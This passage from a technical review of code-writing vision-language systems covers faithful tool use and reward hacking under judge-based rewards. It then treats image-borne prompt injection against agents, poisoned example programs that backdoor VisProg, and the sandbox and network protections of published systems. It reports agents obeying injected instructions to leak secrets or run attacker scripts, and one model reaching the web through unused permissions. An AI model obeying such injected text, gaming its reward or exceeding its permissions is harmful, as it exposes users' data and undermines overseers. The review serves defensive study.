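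Hong and colleagues present the behaviour as a useful ability, and it may well have been, because a full page can contain details that an excerpt leaves out. Nothing suggests that the model was evading a rule, but its code used a permission that the worked examples had never used. Limits or logging on the search tool alone would not have covered pages that Python opened directly. Blocking the sandbox's network access would have stopped those requests whatever the model had learned.

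Other new behaviours stayed within the image, as CodeVision's did. On tasks unlike those in its training, DeepEyesV2 rotated a picture to find its original orientation and simulated paths through a maze, though the maze code had minor faults. *CodeDance* describes a model that learned locating and counting objects as separate skills, then combined them. The paper attributes such behaviour to knowledge from the model's original training, which reinforcement learning then shaped.

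### CodeV's measure of faithful tool use

Software can easily detect a code block that contains only comments, but a working program that crops the wrong part of a photo is harder to detect. Hou and colleagues therefore measured faithful tool use, which requires that the tool's output contain the evidence needed to answer the question and that the answer be based on that evidence. Their main measure tests only whether the output contains the evidence.

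GPT-4o receives the question and one crop at a time, and judges whether the crop clearly shows any object the question mentions. A run counts as faithful if at least one crop passes. DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner both learned to crop photos through reinforcement learning. On V\*, 57% of the correct answers from DeepEyes and 43% of those from Pixel-Reasoner came from runs that counted as faithful.

Hou and colleagues then trained their own model, CodeV, with supervised examples followed by this reward:

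*R* = λ₁*r*(answer) + λ₂*r*(tool)

Here *r*(answer) scores the final answer, and *r*(tool) is the average score of the outputs from the model's code. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ make the answer count more. For visual search, another model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, judges each crop and gives it 1 point if it clearly shows an object from the question, 0.5 for a partial match and 0.25 for no match. The judge does not receive the code or the reasoning, so CodeV cannot raise its score by describing a bad crop persuasively.

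The next table gives accuracy, then the share of all questions with both a correct answer and a passing crop. HRBench-4K and HRBench-8K test models on details in very large images.

| Model | V\* | HRBench-4K | HRBench-8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 84.8% / 49.7% | 73.1% / 24.7% | 69.1% / 6.7% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 79.6% / 34.1% | 70.1% / 20.1% | 68.5% / 7.6% |
| Thyme | 82.7% / 7.0% | 76.8% / 1.0% | 71.2% / 1.2% |
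| CodeV | 84.8% / 68.0% | 76.1% / 33.5% | 71.3% / 13.3% |

CodeV had the highest rate of faithful use on all three benchmarks. About 80% of its correct answers on V\* came with a crop that passed, compared with fewer than 20% on HRBench-8K. It was no more accurate than DeepEyes on V\*, despite an 18-point lead in faithful use.

Thyme's low rates should be read differently because it called tools in fewer than 10% of its runs. Most of its correct answers therefore involved no crop. These answers earn no credit under the measure, even though a model that can already see the answer doesn't need to crop.

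The tool reward's effect on CodeV's faithful rate is uncertain because Hou and colleagues compare that rate with those of other systems, not with that of a copy of CodeV trained without the reward. They do make this comparison for accuracy. With a reward for accuracy alone, the model scored 82.7% on V\*, 2.1 points (about four questions) lower than with the full reward.

### How far the judge can be trusted

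The training judge and the test judge are different models, but they apply almost the same criterion, which is whether the crop clearly shows something the question mentions. CodeV was therefore trained to do nearly what the test measures. Hou and colleagues do not report how often people agree with GPT-4o's judgements.

The rule is also lenient. For the shelf question, a crop showing only the kettle would pass, although nobody could count the mugs from it. The same problem affects one of the paper's own examples of unfaithful use, which asked whether a mailbox was to the left or right of a woman. According to the model's description, the first crop showed her face and a wall but no mailbox. Under the judge's written instructions, that crop should pass because the question mentions the woman.

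A judge that gives rewards can also create new ways to cheat. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, using models without tools and questions about images that the models should either answer or refuse for safety reasons. For the smallest model, a reward that checked for keywords from the correct answer led to reward hacking in 25.5% of responses to clear-cut questions and 30.6% of responses to ambiguous ones. Adding a keyword check for visual evidence raised these rates to 27.7% and 36.7%. In separate tests with charts, a vision-language model that judged the meaning of the evidence reduced reward hacking. This supports CodeV's choice of a model over a keyword list, but another model also decided what counted as hacking in the safety tests.

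### Whether the answer depends on the crop

A relevant crop may still have no influence on the answer. Hou and colleagues tested this on V\* by removing the crops or replacing them with blank images, noise or unrelated parts of the photo. CodeV's reasoning changed in 79% to 90% of cases, and it often tried another crop, but its final answer changed in only 8% to 10%. DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner changed their answers in about 1% to 6% of cases.

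Hou and colleagues take this as evidence that CodeV relies on its tools. The changes in its reasoning partly support this, since they show that it reacts to a bad crop. But it reached the same answer without the right crop about nine times in ten, often by switching to reasoning in words.

In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on six models. They replaced every crop with one of the same shape from elsewhere in the photo and measured accuracy on V\*.

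| Model | Real crops | Random crops | Runs that reached the limit on tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Thyme | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

The random crops made almost no difference to the first three models, possibly in Thyme's case because it seldom requests a crop. Accuracy collapsed for the other three, partly because they lost useful evidence and partly because they often detected that the crop was wrong and kept requesting another until they ran out of calls. When Wang and colleagues forced an answer at that point, accuracy recovered somewhat but stayed well below normal.

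To separate the effect of a crop's content from the effect of asking for one, Wang and colleagues also calculated a "visual evidence gain" for single calls:

VEG = *g*(real crop) − *g*(random crop)

Here *g* is the probability the model gives to the correct option minus the probability it gives to the most probable wrong one. For DeepEyes, *g* rose by an average of 0.412 after a call that returned the real crop and by 0.359 after the same call with a random crop. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on what the crop showed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the rises were 0.200 and 0.001, so nearly all of the gain came from the content of the crop.

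Wang and colleagues classify 72.8% of DeepEyes's runs on V\* and 70.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B's as "calling without looking". The label fits DeepEyes better than Qwen3-VL-8B, whose runs fell into this group mainly because the model was already almost certain of the answer before the crop call. Those calls waste computing time, but they do not show that the model would ignore a crop it needed.

They suggest that rewarding only the final answer causes these behaviors, and the pilots with DeepEyesV2 make this plausible. Testing it would require training otherwise identical models with different rewards, which Wang and colleagues leave to future work.

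### Useful output that the model cannot read

Sometimes a model needs a tool's output, receives it and still gains little. Janjua, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* that the form of the output is often the cause. For example, a depth tool returns a picture in which brightness represents distance. When they asked GPT-5 Mini to write down the depths in such a picture, it ordered the areas reasonably well on a three-by-three grid but nearly at random on finer grids.

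Their method, Perception Programs, converts the tool's output into structured text before the model receives it. For depth, it divides the picture into a grid and lists each cell's position and its nearest and farthest values. It also states which neighbouring cells are in front of others. The model needs no further training. The researchers compared three conditions on tasks from BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception:

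| Model and task | No tool | Original tool output | Output as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, relative depth | 52.42% | 65.05% | 81.45% |
| GPT-5 Mini, comparing camera views | 41.35% | 45.11% | 86.47% |
| GPT-5 Mini, jigsaw | 76.00% | 66.00% | 91.33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, comparing camera views | 48.12% | 33.83% | 63.91% |

The original output made two of these four results worse, while the text improved all four. Some of the gain probably came from the conversion to text, which does part of the reasoning. For the camera task, it reduces the movement in each cell to "left" or "right". For the jigsaw, the text gives similarity scores for the edges of the pieces, while the original output shows pictures of the completed puzzle, so the two conditions contain different evidence. The researchers also chose six tasks with an obvious matching tool and fixed that choice in advance.

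The same idea could apply to generated code. A program for the shelf question could print each mug's position relative to the kettle instead of returning a coloured map. This would help only if the positions were right, since Janjua and colleagues note that the tool's errors carry over into the text.

A model can ignore clear visual evidence when it strongly expects a different answer. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, gave Gemini Flash models a fixed set of drawing and cropping tools for questions about optical illusions. In some pictures, lines that only look bent in the usual illusion really were bent. The models usually drew a straight reference line in the right place, and the enlarged picture showed the other line curving away from it, but they often still reported that both lines were straight. Wang and Wang give no rate for this error. They suspect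 that models have learned from so many genuine illusions that they expect every similar picture to be one.

In another of their examples, a tool returned the evidence as text, in the form of the colour codes `#8F8F8F` and `#909090`. The model noted the difference but called the colours "effectively the same". This is less clearly a mistake, because the two greys are one step apart on a scale of 256, and Wang and Wang found that image compression can create differences of several steps. The model would need to know how accurate the tool's measurements are to judge whether such a small difference matters, and the colour codes do not include that information.

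## Instructions hidden in images and poisoned examples

None of the failures described so far needed an attacker. But an attacker who controls part of a photo can put instructions in it for the model to read, and one who controls the example programs can teach the model to write harmful code. Researchers have tested injected images mostly on agents that operate a computer through screenshots or follow illustrated instructions, but they have tested poisoned examples on VisProg itself.

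### From a photo to running code

Suppose a box on the kitchen shelf carries printed text addressed to the model. Five things would have to happen before that text did any damage:

1. The model reads the text.
2. It treats the text as an instruction instead of as part of the scene.
3. The instruction changes a program that the model writes, or a tool description from which a model later writes a program.
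4. The interpreter runs the program without an error.
5. The program has permission to do what the attacker wants.

If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the chance of all five happening would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Reliably blocking any one step would be enough to stop the attack. The Python interpreter doesn't provide this defence because it has no record of why the model wrote a line.

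Text hidden in a photo can change the code directly only if the model sees the photo before writing the code, as in PyVision but not in ViperGPT. In a system that keeps its tools, such as ToolSmith, the text could in principle also influence a tool description, and the resulting tool might stay in the catalogue long after the system has finished with the photo.

### Why running code raises the stakes

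If an injection changes only a text answer, the user gets a wrong answer, such as a miscount of mugs, and can check it against the photo. A program acts before the user reads anything, and it can affect things unrelated to the question even when its answer is right. In *MMSkillRisk*, the agent both finished the user's task and carried out the attacker's operation in 36.5% of cases. For GPT-5.6-sol, the share was 72.2%.

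Code also gives the model fewer chances to stop. An agent that clicks through a website calls the model before each click, so the model might detect a problem. But a program can perform many operations after one bad decision without calling the model again.

The effects of an attack can also outlast the conversation. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) attacked a simulated version of OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines and can connect to a public chat channel. They tried to make the agent overwrite one of its settings files, which it loads every time it starts. A text message alone succeeded in 0 of 100 cases with GPT-5.5 and 32 of 100 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A message with an injected image succeeded in 90 and 100 cases, respectively.

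They then repeated the attack on a real OpenClaw installation, where the agent downloaded and ran a malicious script. The image therefore led to code execution, but the code was the attacker's script rather than a program the model had written to examine an image.

### What each study counts as success

Published success rates for image-borne injection range from 0% to 100%, partly because studies measure success at different stages of the attack. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted an attack as successful if the model returned the attacker's text. *VPI-BENCH* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) required the agent to complete the attacker's task, such as sending out a private file. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) inspected the machine afterwards to see whether the intended change had happened.

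| Study | Models | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagaraja and colleagues | GPT-4-turbo | The model returned the attacker's text | Up to 64% with text made hard for people to see |
| *MMA-SafetyBench* | Nine, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet | The model chose to click a forged button, or its answer contained the attacker's content | 55.2% on average |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | The model called the exact tool the attacker wanted, with the exact inputs | 47%, 47%, 85% |
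| *MMSkillRisk* | Nine combinations of model and agent software | The agent submitted the unauthorised operation | 43.1% overall |
| Cao and colleagues | Eight agents, built on models from 2024 and 2025 | The agent completed the attacker's task | Up to 51% for computer-use agents and 100% for browser agents |
| Liu, Sun and colleagues | Five small open models | A check of the machine found the intended change | 20.3% overall |

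The 64% figure is the weakest evidence about code. It comes from GPT-4-turbo, an old model, which received photos of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset with no accompanying question or other text. The model therefore had no user request to follow instead of the injected text. When the injected text was conspicuous, attacks succeeded 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the wording.

Cao and colleagues provide a baseline for 2025 with 306 test cases on imitations of a shop, a travel site, a news site, a messaging service and an email service. Their computer-use agents worked from screenshots and could open files and run commands, while their browser agents could use only web pages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 51% of the attacks on the messaging service and none on the news site. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each attack had succeeded, and they agreed with human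 labels 95% of the time.

Chen and colleagues tried the same style of injection on newer models and found it much weaker. It produced the attacker's tool call in 0% of cases with Claude Opus 4.7, 9% with GPT-5.5 and 18% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their own attack did better, largely because another language model rewrote the text after each failure, with up to 1,600 attempts per case. Without this rewriting, text that had worked in earlier attacks succeeded in only 6% of cases with GPT-5.5 and with Claude Opus 4.7, but in 75% with Gemini. Newer models may therefore resist a fixed attack well but remain vulnerable to an attacker who keeps revising the text.

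In each of the 100 cases behind these figures, the user asked an ordinary question about a picture of a document, and the developer's instructions allowed the tool only if the user's request required it. In a separate test, the developer's instructions contained invented personal details that the model was supposed to keep secret. When shown injected images, Claude Opus 4.7 revealed the chosen detail in 90% of cases, and the other two commercial models each did so in 99%. Leaking a secret was easier than producing an exact tool call, which fails if one name is misspelled.

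### Attacks that fail along the way

Liu, Sun and colleagues measured the same attacks at three points. Their agents had a harmless task, such as writing a short work log, and visited a web page that contained an altered image patch. The patch held no readable instruction, but the researchers had trained it separately for each model, with access to the model's internals, to make the model produce a particular terminal command. The 600 cases covered 15 attack goals, including copying private files and stopping a service.

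| Point in the process | Cases | Share of all 600 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output contained the attacker's command | 507 | 84.5% |
| The agent's software accepted the output as the intended action | 282 | 47.0% |
| The machine showed the intended change | 122 | 20.3% |

Nearly half of the attacks that reached parsing, where software turns the model's text into an action, failed there. Some models surrounded the command with explanations or left it incomplete. More than half of the remaining attacks failed during execution, for instance because the agent typed into the wrong window. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model trained to operate screens, produced the command in every case but never changed the machine. Qwen3.5-4B produced it in 89.2% of cases and changed the machine in 55.8%.

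The loss at the parsing step may be overstated. *AgentHijack* describes the 84.5% as an offline measurement in one place and an online measurement in another. If it was offline, some of the drop to 47.0% came from displaying the patch on a real web page, which can crop or compress it. Either way, the patches were fragile. One that worked in 11 of 12 trials at its original position failed in all 96 trials across eight other positions.

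Attacks on a system that runs Python would probably fail less often in this way, because its software passes the model's code straight to the interpreter without having to find a window or click a button. The agents traced in *MMSkillRisk* could also run commands directly. They attempted the malicious operation in 42.1% of cases, and every attempt counted as successful, partly because submitting the operation was enough for success. The other attacks failed earlier. The agents opened the image in nearly every case, noticed the malicious instruction in 84.3% of cases and acted on it in half of those.

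### Images compared with text

The agents in *MMSkillRisk* used skills, which are shareable packages of instructions, tools and example pictures for one kind of task. The attacker altered a picture so that a malicious step looked like a normal part of the procedure. The 108 cases covered five goals: stealing data, gaining extra permissions, making a lasting change, destroying data and tampering with the agent's output.

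For comparison, the researchers wrote the same malicious step in the package's text and left the pictures clean. The attack succeeded in 43.1% of cases with pictures and 26.7% with text. It succeeded more often with pictures in all nine combinations of model and agent software, by between 3.7 and 33.3 percentage points. Across all cases, agents decided to follow or tried to follow an instruction from a picture 45.3% of the time.

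In the picture condition, the attacker had also edited the package's text to direct the agent to the altered part of the picture, so these results do not show that a picture alone is more effective than text. For Kimi-K3, the attack worked best when it combined the picture with supporting text. When the researchers restored the original text and kept the altered pictures, the success rate fell from 38.0% to 7.4% in one agent program, Codex, and from 17.6% to 1.9% in another, Claude Code. Both rates were lower than those of the text version, which succeeded 14.8% of the time in Codex and 13.0% in Claude Code.

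The surrounding software also made a difference. The researchers ran three models in both Codex and Claude Code, and all three followed the attacker more often in Codex, by 4.6 to 20.4 percentage points. GPT-5.6-sol in Codex had the highest rate, 81.5%, and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code had the lowest, 12.0%. Neither of these models ran in both programs, so the gap between them reflects the software as well as the models.

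Five scanners that check skills before installation flagged only 2.8% to 11.1% of the poisoned packages, and slightly larger shares of the clean ones. The scanners mainly inspect text and code, but the malicious step was in an image.

### Poisoned example programs in VisProg

VisProg's language model never sees the photo, so it is safe from instructions hidden there. It does see example programs, however, and Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used these to attack it in *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*. They replaced some of the examples with poisoned ones that taught the model to call an extra function whenever the user's request contained a certain common word. They also supplied the function, which had an ordinary name and did nothing unusual unless a particular object appeared in the photo.

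For the shelf question, suppose the word was "red" and the object was a toaster. The model would add the extra call because the question mentions red mugs. The program would then count the mugs as usual unless the shelf held a toaster, in which case it would return whatever answer the attacker chose. The toaster carries no text, so a filter that looks for instructions in images would find nothing.

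GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the programs from prompts that each contained eight examples, four of them poisoned. In the two question-answering tasks, an attack succeeded if the attacker's answer replaced the real one. In the other two tasks, it succeeded if the edit or label was applied to the object the attacker chose.

| Task | Accuracy with clean examples | Accuracy with poisoned examples, no triggers | Attack success with both triggers |
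|---|---|---|---|
| Judging statements about two photos | 62.4% | 61.9% | 90.5% |
| GQA questions | 50.5% | 48.8% | 86.6% |
| Image editing | 66.4% | 63.0% | 87.0% |
| Labelling objects using outside knowledge | 77.6% | 76.8% | 92.5% |

Liu, Zhou and colleagues report that normal accuracy changed by no more than 3%. This holds for three of the tasks, but image editing lost 3.4 points. When requests did not contain the trigger word, the model still added the extra call to between 7% and 11% of programs.

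Besides causing wrong answers, these attacks can slow a system down or leak private images. In one version, the extra function ran a large image generator in the background, which raised the average time for an edit from 3.1 to 12.3 seconds. A similar attack on a small robot car, whose control code came from a language model, sent camera pictures of people's faces to the attacker in 90% of trials.

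This attack requires considerable access, since someone who can install a function in a system has already broken into part of it, even without the poisoned examples. The examples make the attack harder to notice because they make the model call that function only for selected requests. There is no reason to assume that a model more capable than GPT-3.5-turbo, which is old, would be safer. When Gemini wrote the programs for the two-photo task, the attack's success rate rose to 94.3%. The researchers suggest that Gemini learns better from examples, including poisoned ones.

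### Why accuracy tests would miss it

Few questions in an ordinary test set would contain both triggers. Suppose the word appears in 5% of questions and the object in 2% of photos, independently. Both would then appear in one question in 1,000. Even if the attack worked every time, it would lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions with an accuracy near 50%, chance alone can move the score by about 3 points in either direction.

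Accuracy tests also miss any harm that doesn't change the answer, such as theft of the photo. ToolSmith's trial run would probably miss the attack too, because a minimal made-up input is unlikely to contain the trigger.

Reading the generated programs did not help much either. Liu, Zhou and colleagues showed 20 poisoned programs to five Python developers, and none found anything suspicious, because the harmful part was inside a function whose code they could not see. When they could read all the code, they identified 65% of the programs, taking an average of 15.4 minutes per check. Software for detecting backdoors in Python caught 5%. Adding up to eight clean examples to the prompt lowered the attack's success rate only from 95.2% to 80.6%.

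These results are a reason to check where examples and functions come from before using them. Testing could still help if the tests recorded running time, file access and network connections as well as the answers.

### How far the results apply to systems that write image tools

No published study appears to have measured image-borne injection on a system that writes its own code or tools for examining images. The direct attacks on visual program synthesis used either poisoned examples or harmful requests from the user. *BadRobot* (2024), a study of how to make robot-controlling agents accept such requests, included VisProg and concluded that people could exploit it for malicious purposes.

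The tool-call test by Chen and colleagues comes closest to a system like PyVision, because a user asks an ordinary question about a picture and the model sees the picture before it acts. Their figures could be too low for PyVision, though. When a model wrote Python code for the attacker's action instead of a proper tool call, they counted the attack as failed because nothing would run the code, whereas PyVision runs the Python that its model writes.

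Other differences suggest that real attacks would succeed less often than those in the main test, where the attacker knew the user's question and could try out images on the same model. Images prepared with Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 20% of cases when shown to GPT-5.5 and 39% when shown to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone who puts text on a product box has even less information, because they don't know which model will see the photo or what the user will ask.

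The user's task probably also matters. On the email service, Cao and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.67% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in only 16.67% when the user asked for a summary. Sending a message fits naturally with replying to emails, but much less with summarising them or counting mugs. But an attacker's file operation may not stand out when the model already writes code to open and save pictures.

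The studies make it likely that an injected image could change the code that a system like PyVision writes, but how often this would happen is unknown. Measuring this would require running such a system on injected images and recording what its programs do.

### Telling the model to ignore the image

The simplest defence is to add an instruction to the model. *MMA-SafetyBench* tested this on 1,083 sequences of agent steps with forged warnings, buttons or notices inserted. The instruction told the agent to refuse malicious or illegal activity and gave this rule priority over later instructions. Average attack success fell from 55.20% to 19.54%, with decreases for all nine models in all five settings.

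The original prompts were unusually favourable to the attacker because they encouraged agents to act on urgent or administrative messages. This explains only a small part of the improvement, since attacks still succeeded in an average of 50.60% of cases with a neutral prompt. With the safety instruction, average success rates varied widely between settings. Attacks succeeded in about 14% of cases on documents, the setting most like answering questions about a photo, but GLM-4.6V still followed them in 46.89% of cases on desktop screens.

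Cao and colleagues had found no significant benefit from a warning in 2025, since it lowered success for some combinations of model and website and raised it for others. The two studies used different models, warnings and definitions of success, any of which could explain the disagreement. The model clearly matters. Chen and colleagues tried several defences against images that had been prepared for undefended models:

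| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| An instruction to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| An instruction to call tools only at the user's request | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Shrinking the image and enlarging it again | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Extracting the text, removing suspected injections and adding a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
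| Extracting all the text and marking it as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

An instruction that nearly stopped the attack on Claude Opus 4.7 barely protected GPT-5.5. Shrinking the image worked best for GPT-5.5, but it removes the fine detail that systems like PyVision look for by cropping and enlarging images.

Attackers can also adapt to a defence they know about. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) let attackers revise a forged pop-up for up to ten rounds, based on how the defence responded. The defences included warnings in the prompt, detectors that inspect the page and guards that check each proposed action. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the final harmful step, such as downloading a file, before any alarm. The average success rate was 91.87% across ten defence set-ups for computer-use agents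 and 91.99% across eleven for browser agents. The 19.54% in *MMA-SafetyBench* came from fixed attacks, so it probably underestimates what a determined attacker could achieve.

### Separating trusted from untrusted content

Marking the extracted text as untrusted, the last defence in the table, is a mild form of separation. The model is told which text came from the image, but it still reads that text and could still obey it. A stricter form keeps the image away from the model that writes the code. Surís and colleagues describe ViperGPT in two steps:

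*z* = π(*q*)

*r* = φ(*x*, *z*)

The model π writes the program *z* from the question *q*, and the interpreter φ then runs *z* on the image *x* to produce the result *r*. Because π does not receive the image, nothing in the image can add a command to the program. The purpose of this order is to answer questions, and the protection is a side effect.

The protection is limited because text in the photo can still affect which lines of the program run. It also prevents the model from adapting its code to the photo the way PyVision does. A loop that showed each result to the code-writing model would reintroduce the untrusted content.

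This separation does not protect the other inputs either. VisProg also writes its program before it receives the image, and the poisoned examples still worked on it.

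## How published visual systems confine the code

Developers can use several layers of protection to limit the damage a generated program could do, from quickly checking the code to running it in a separate virtual machine. Published visual systems mostly rely on the lighter layers, and most of their descriptions do not mention whether the code can reach the internet.

### A switch that controls whether the code runs

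ViperGPT's only documented safeguard is that automatic execution is off by default. Surís and colleagues chose this default because, as they warn in the README for their public code, running ViperGPT can be dangerous: "we do not have direct control over this code". Users must turn automatic execution on to process a whole set of questions automatically. Otherwise, they run each program by hand. The researchers recommend a sandbox but leave users to set one up.

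Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code distinguishes permission settings, which determine whether a command runs, from isolation, which determines what a running command can reach. ViperGPT's setting controls only permission, so once a user turns it on, it places no limits on what a program can do.

Surís and colleagues consider malicious code unlikely because ViperGPT's prompts describe no dangerous functions, such as ones for working with files. This omission makes harmful code less likely, but the interpreter would still run any that the model wrote. They say the risk grows if a developer changes the available functions, and they advise special care with large batches of questions. Nobody is likely to read every program in a batch of thousands.

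### Scans and allow-lists

A scan checks the program before it runs and rejects it if it contains a forbidden operation. In Thyme, Zhang and colleagues scan for a list of dangerous operations that includes deleting, moving and renaming files. If the scan finds one, the sandbox skips the code and returns an error.

The scan can prevent a common kind of accident. If a model wrote a program that cropped the shelf photo, saved the crop and then deleted the original to tidy up, the scan would stop the program before the user lost the photo. But Zhang and colleagues name only operations that change files, so the scan as they describe it doesn't protect data from theft.

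An allow-list permits only the operations on it, so it blocks a dangerous operation even if the developer forgot about it, whereas a list of forbidden operations would let it through. But an allow-list also blocks any harmless operation the developer forgot. VisProg's restricted language works much like an allow-list, since its programs can call only the modules that developers have registered.

Sun and colleagues state that ToolSmith uses an "AST allow-list". An abstract syntax tree (AST) represents a program's structure, so a checker can distinguish a real function call from the same word in a comment. However, they describe ToolSmith's check on new tools as a scan for dangerous patterns, which uses a list of forbidden operations. The system may use both. The paper prints neither list, so a reader cannot judge how strict the check is.

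### Separate processes and time limits

PyVision runs each piece of code in a separate operating system process with its own memory, so that a crash in that code leaves the rest of the system running.

A separate process normally inherits the permissions of the account that started it, so it can open any file that account can. PyVision also passes images and results between the model and the code as variables instead of files, which Zhao and colleagues call "file-system safe I/O". The code then doesn't need to open files on the host computer, but this design doesn't prevent it from doing so. Zhao and colleagues call the platform secure, but they describe no block on file access and no time limit.

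The operating system can restrict a process much more tightly. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell, its software for confining agents, runs the process under an account without special privileges, lets it open only the folders the developer has listed, and blocks its attempts to gain further privileges. The operating system enforces these rules while the program runs, so they apply however the code is written. Sun and colleagues describe ToolSmith's confinement as a "process-level sandbox", which could mean restrictions like these or only a separate process.

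A time limit stops endless loops and keeps one program from occupying a shared computer. Thyme, for example, stops code after 10 seconds. A time limit does little to prevent quick damage, since deleting a file takes a fraction of a second. It also has to account for repeated runs. *S1-VL* (2026), from ScienceOne AI, describes a model for scientific images that can run code for up to 60 seconds per turn over up to eight turns, so one question could use up to eight minutes of computing time.

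### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives a program its own set of files and its own view of the computer. The developer chooses which outside folders to share with it and can cap its memory and processor use. Deleting the container removes the files inside it. But containers on the same machine normally share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let a program escape the container.

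A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. To reach the host computer, a program would have to get past both that kernel and the software that simulates the hardware. Virtual machines usually take longer to start and use more memory than containers.

NVIDIA's *Sandbox for code execution* describes a sandbox that runs model-written code in Docker, a widely used container system, and states that this sandbox is "not fully secure". NVIDIA strongly encourages users to set up a virtual machine where the code has no special privileges and cannot connect to outside networks unless it needs to.

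VLM-in-Sandbox also uses Docker. Yang and colleagues say they use it to fix library versions, isolate one attempt at a question from the next, and clean up files afterwards. These are mainly good experimental practice, and the researchers do not present the container as a defence against attackers. The container still matters for security because the model can run general system commands as well as Python. Other developers can replace Docker with another environment, which could make an installation more or less secure.

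S1-VL runs its code in AIO Sandbox, an existing package that combines Python, a command line and a file system. Each task gets its own Python session, which keeps its variables between turns, and the system destroys the session when the task ends. One user's photo should therefore not remain in memory when the next user's program runs. Separate sessions do not limit what the code can do during a task. The model can save temporary pictures to a folder, and the paper's description of the sandbox does not state whether the system empties it.

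### Network access and credentials

Anthropic argues that a sandbox must restrict both file and network access. A compromised agent could otherwise send out private files, such as login keys for other computers, over an unrestricted network connection, or use unrestricted file access to tamper with the system and gain network access.

File restrictions cannot protect the user's photo, because the code has to open it, but blocking the network would keep the code from sending the photo directly to another machine.

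S1-VL's instructions tell the model that internet access is off and that web requests will fail. The sandbox may actually block access, but the paper does not explain how. Without such a block, a model that ignored the instructions could still connect.

ToolSmith's generated tools need network access because they call the base tools through web requests to an address on the same computer. The model's instructions permit a library for these requests but forbid contacting outside services directly. Sun and colleagues describe no technical block on other addresses. A developer could block them without disabling the generated tools, whose permitted requests all go to the local address. The base tools would still need the internet to search and fetch pages.

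PyVision, Thyme and VLM-in-Sandbox describe their sandboxes without mentioning network access. DeepEyesV2's unexpected visits to web pages showed that this omission matters even without an attacker.

Credentials need protection too. Under ViperGPT's set-up instructions, the user saves an OpenAI access key in a file in the project folder, which leaves the key on the computer that runs the generated code. A safer design would run the models that need keys outside the sandbox and let the generated program send them requests. ViperGPT already has much of the structure for this, because its multiprocessing mode runs each model in its own process and sends it requests through a queue. Surís and colleagues built this mode to process many questions at once, but a developer could use the same division to confine the generated programs and keep the keys with the models.

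### What the researchers claim and document

The table compares the developers' claims with the measures they describe. The last column lists what is missing from their sandbox descriptions or, for ViperGPT, from its README.

| System | Claim about safety | Documented measures | Network access | Missing from the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViperGPT | Running the code can be dangerous | Automatic execution off by default | No restriction described | Limits on files, time and memory |
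| PyVision | Secure platform | Separate process for each piece of code; data passed as variables | Not mentioned | Limits on file access, time and memory |
| Thyme | Code isolated from the local system | Scan for listed dangerous operations; 10-second limit | Not mentioned | Any container or restricted account; memory limit |
| ToolSmith | Sufficient to block accidental misuse | Allow-list, process-level sandbox and time limit | Instruction not to contact outside services directly | The allow-list itself; what the process can open |
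| S1-VL | Secure sandbox | New session for each task, destroyed afterwards; 60-second limit | Off, according to the model's instructions | How the sandbox blocks the network; memory limit |
| VLM-in-Sandbox | Isolated attempts; no claim about attackers | Docker container | Not mentioned | The permissions of the account inside the container |

Thyme has the widest gap between claim and evidence. Zhang and colleagues write that the scan and the time limit help isolate the code from the local system, but neither separates the code from the computer's files. The released software may contain further protections the paper omits.

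Researchers may have run their tests under protections that their paper does not mention. For example, a university or company may block outside connections for a whole group of computers, and the researchers might not think to report it. Someone who installs the system elsewhere would not have that block, so network access is worth documenting even when the researchers did not have to configure it.

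### Protection against accidents and against attackers

Sun and colleagues claim only that ToolSmith's measures are sufficient against accidental misuse. This is narrower and more useful than calling them "secure", because a measure that works well against accidents can work poorly against attackers.

Model-written code might accidentally delete the wrong file with an ordinary command or run a loop that never ends. Because these mistakes aren't designed to evade safeguards, a scan for common file operations and a short time limit should stop many of them. However, Sun and colleagues report no test of how many such mistakes ToolSmith's measures stop.

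An attacker can keep changing the attack until something works, as in the pop-up experiments described earlier. Scans and allow-lists depend on correctly identifying dangerous programs from their code. Stronger limits apply even when a dangerous program goes undetected, because it cannot read an access key that is not in the sandbox or use a network connection that the sandbox does not have. To get around these limits, an attacker would have to find a flaw in the sandbox or another route that the developer left open.

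The right level of protection therefore depends on who can supply the inputs. Thyme's scan and time limit may be reasonable for a researcher running a familiar benchmark on a computer with nothing valuable on it. They would be weak protection for a public service that accepts photos and questions from strangers.

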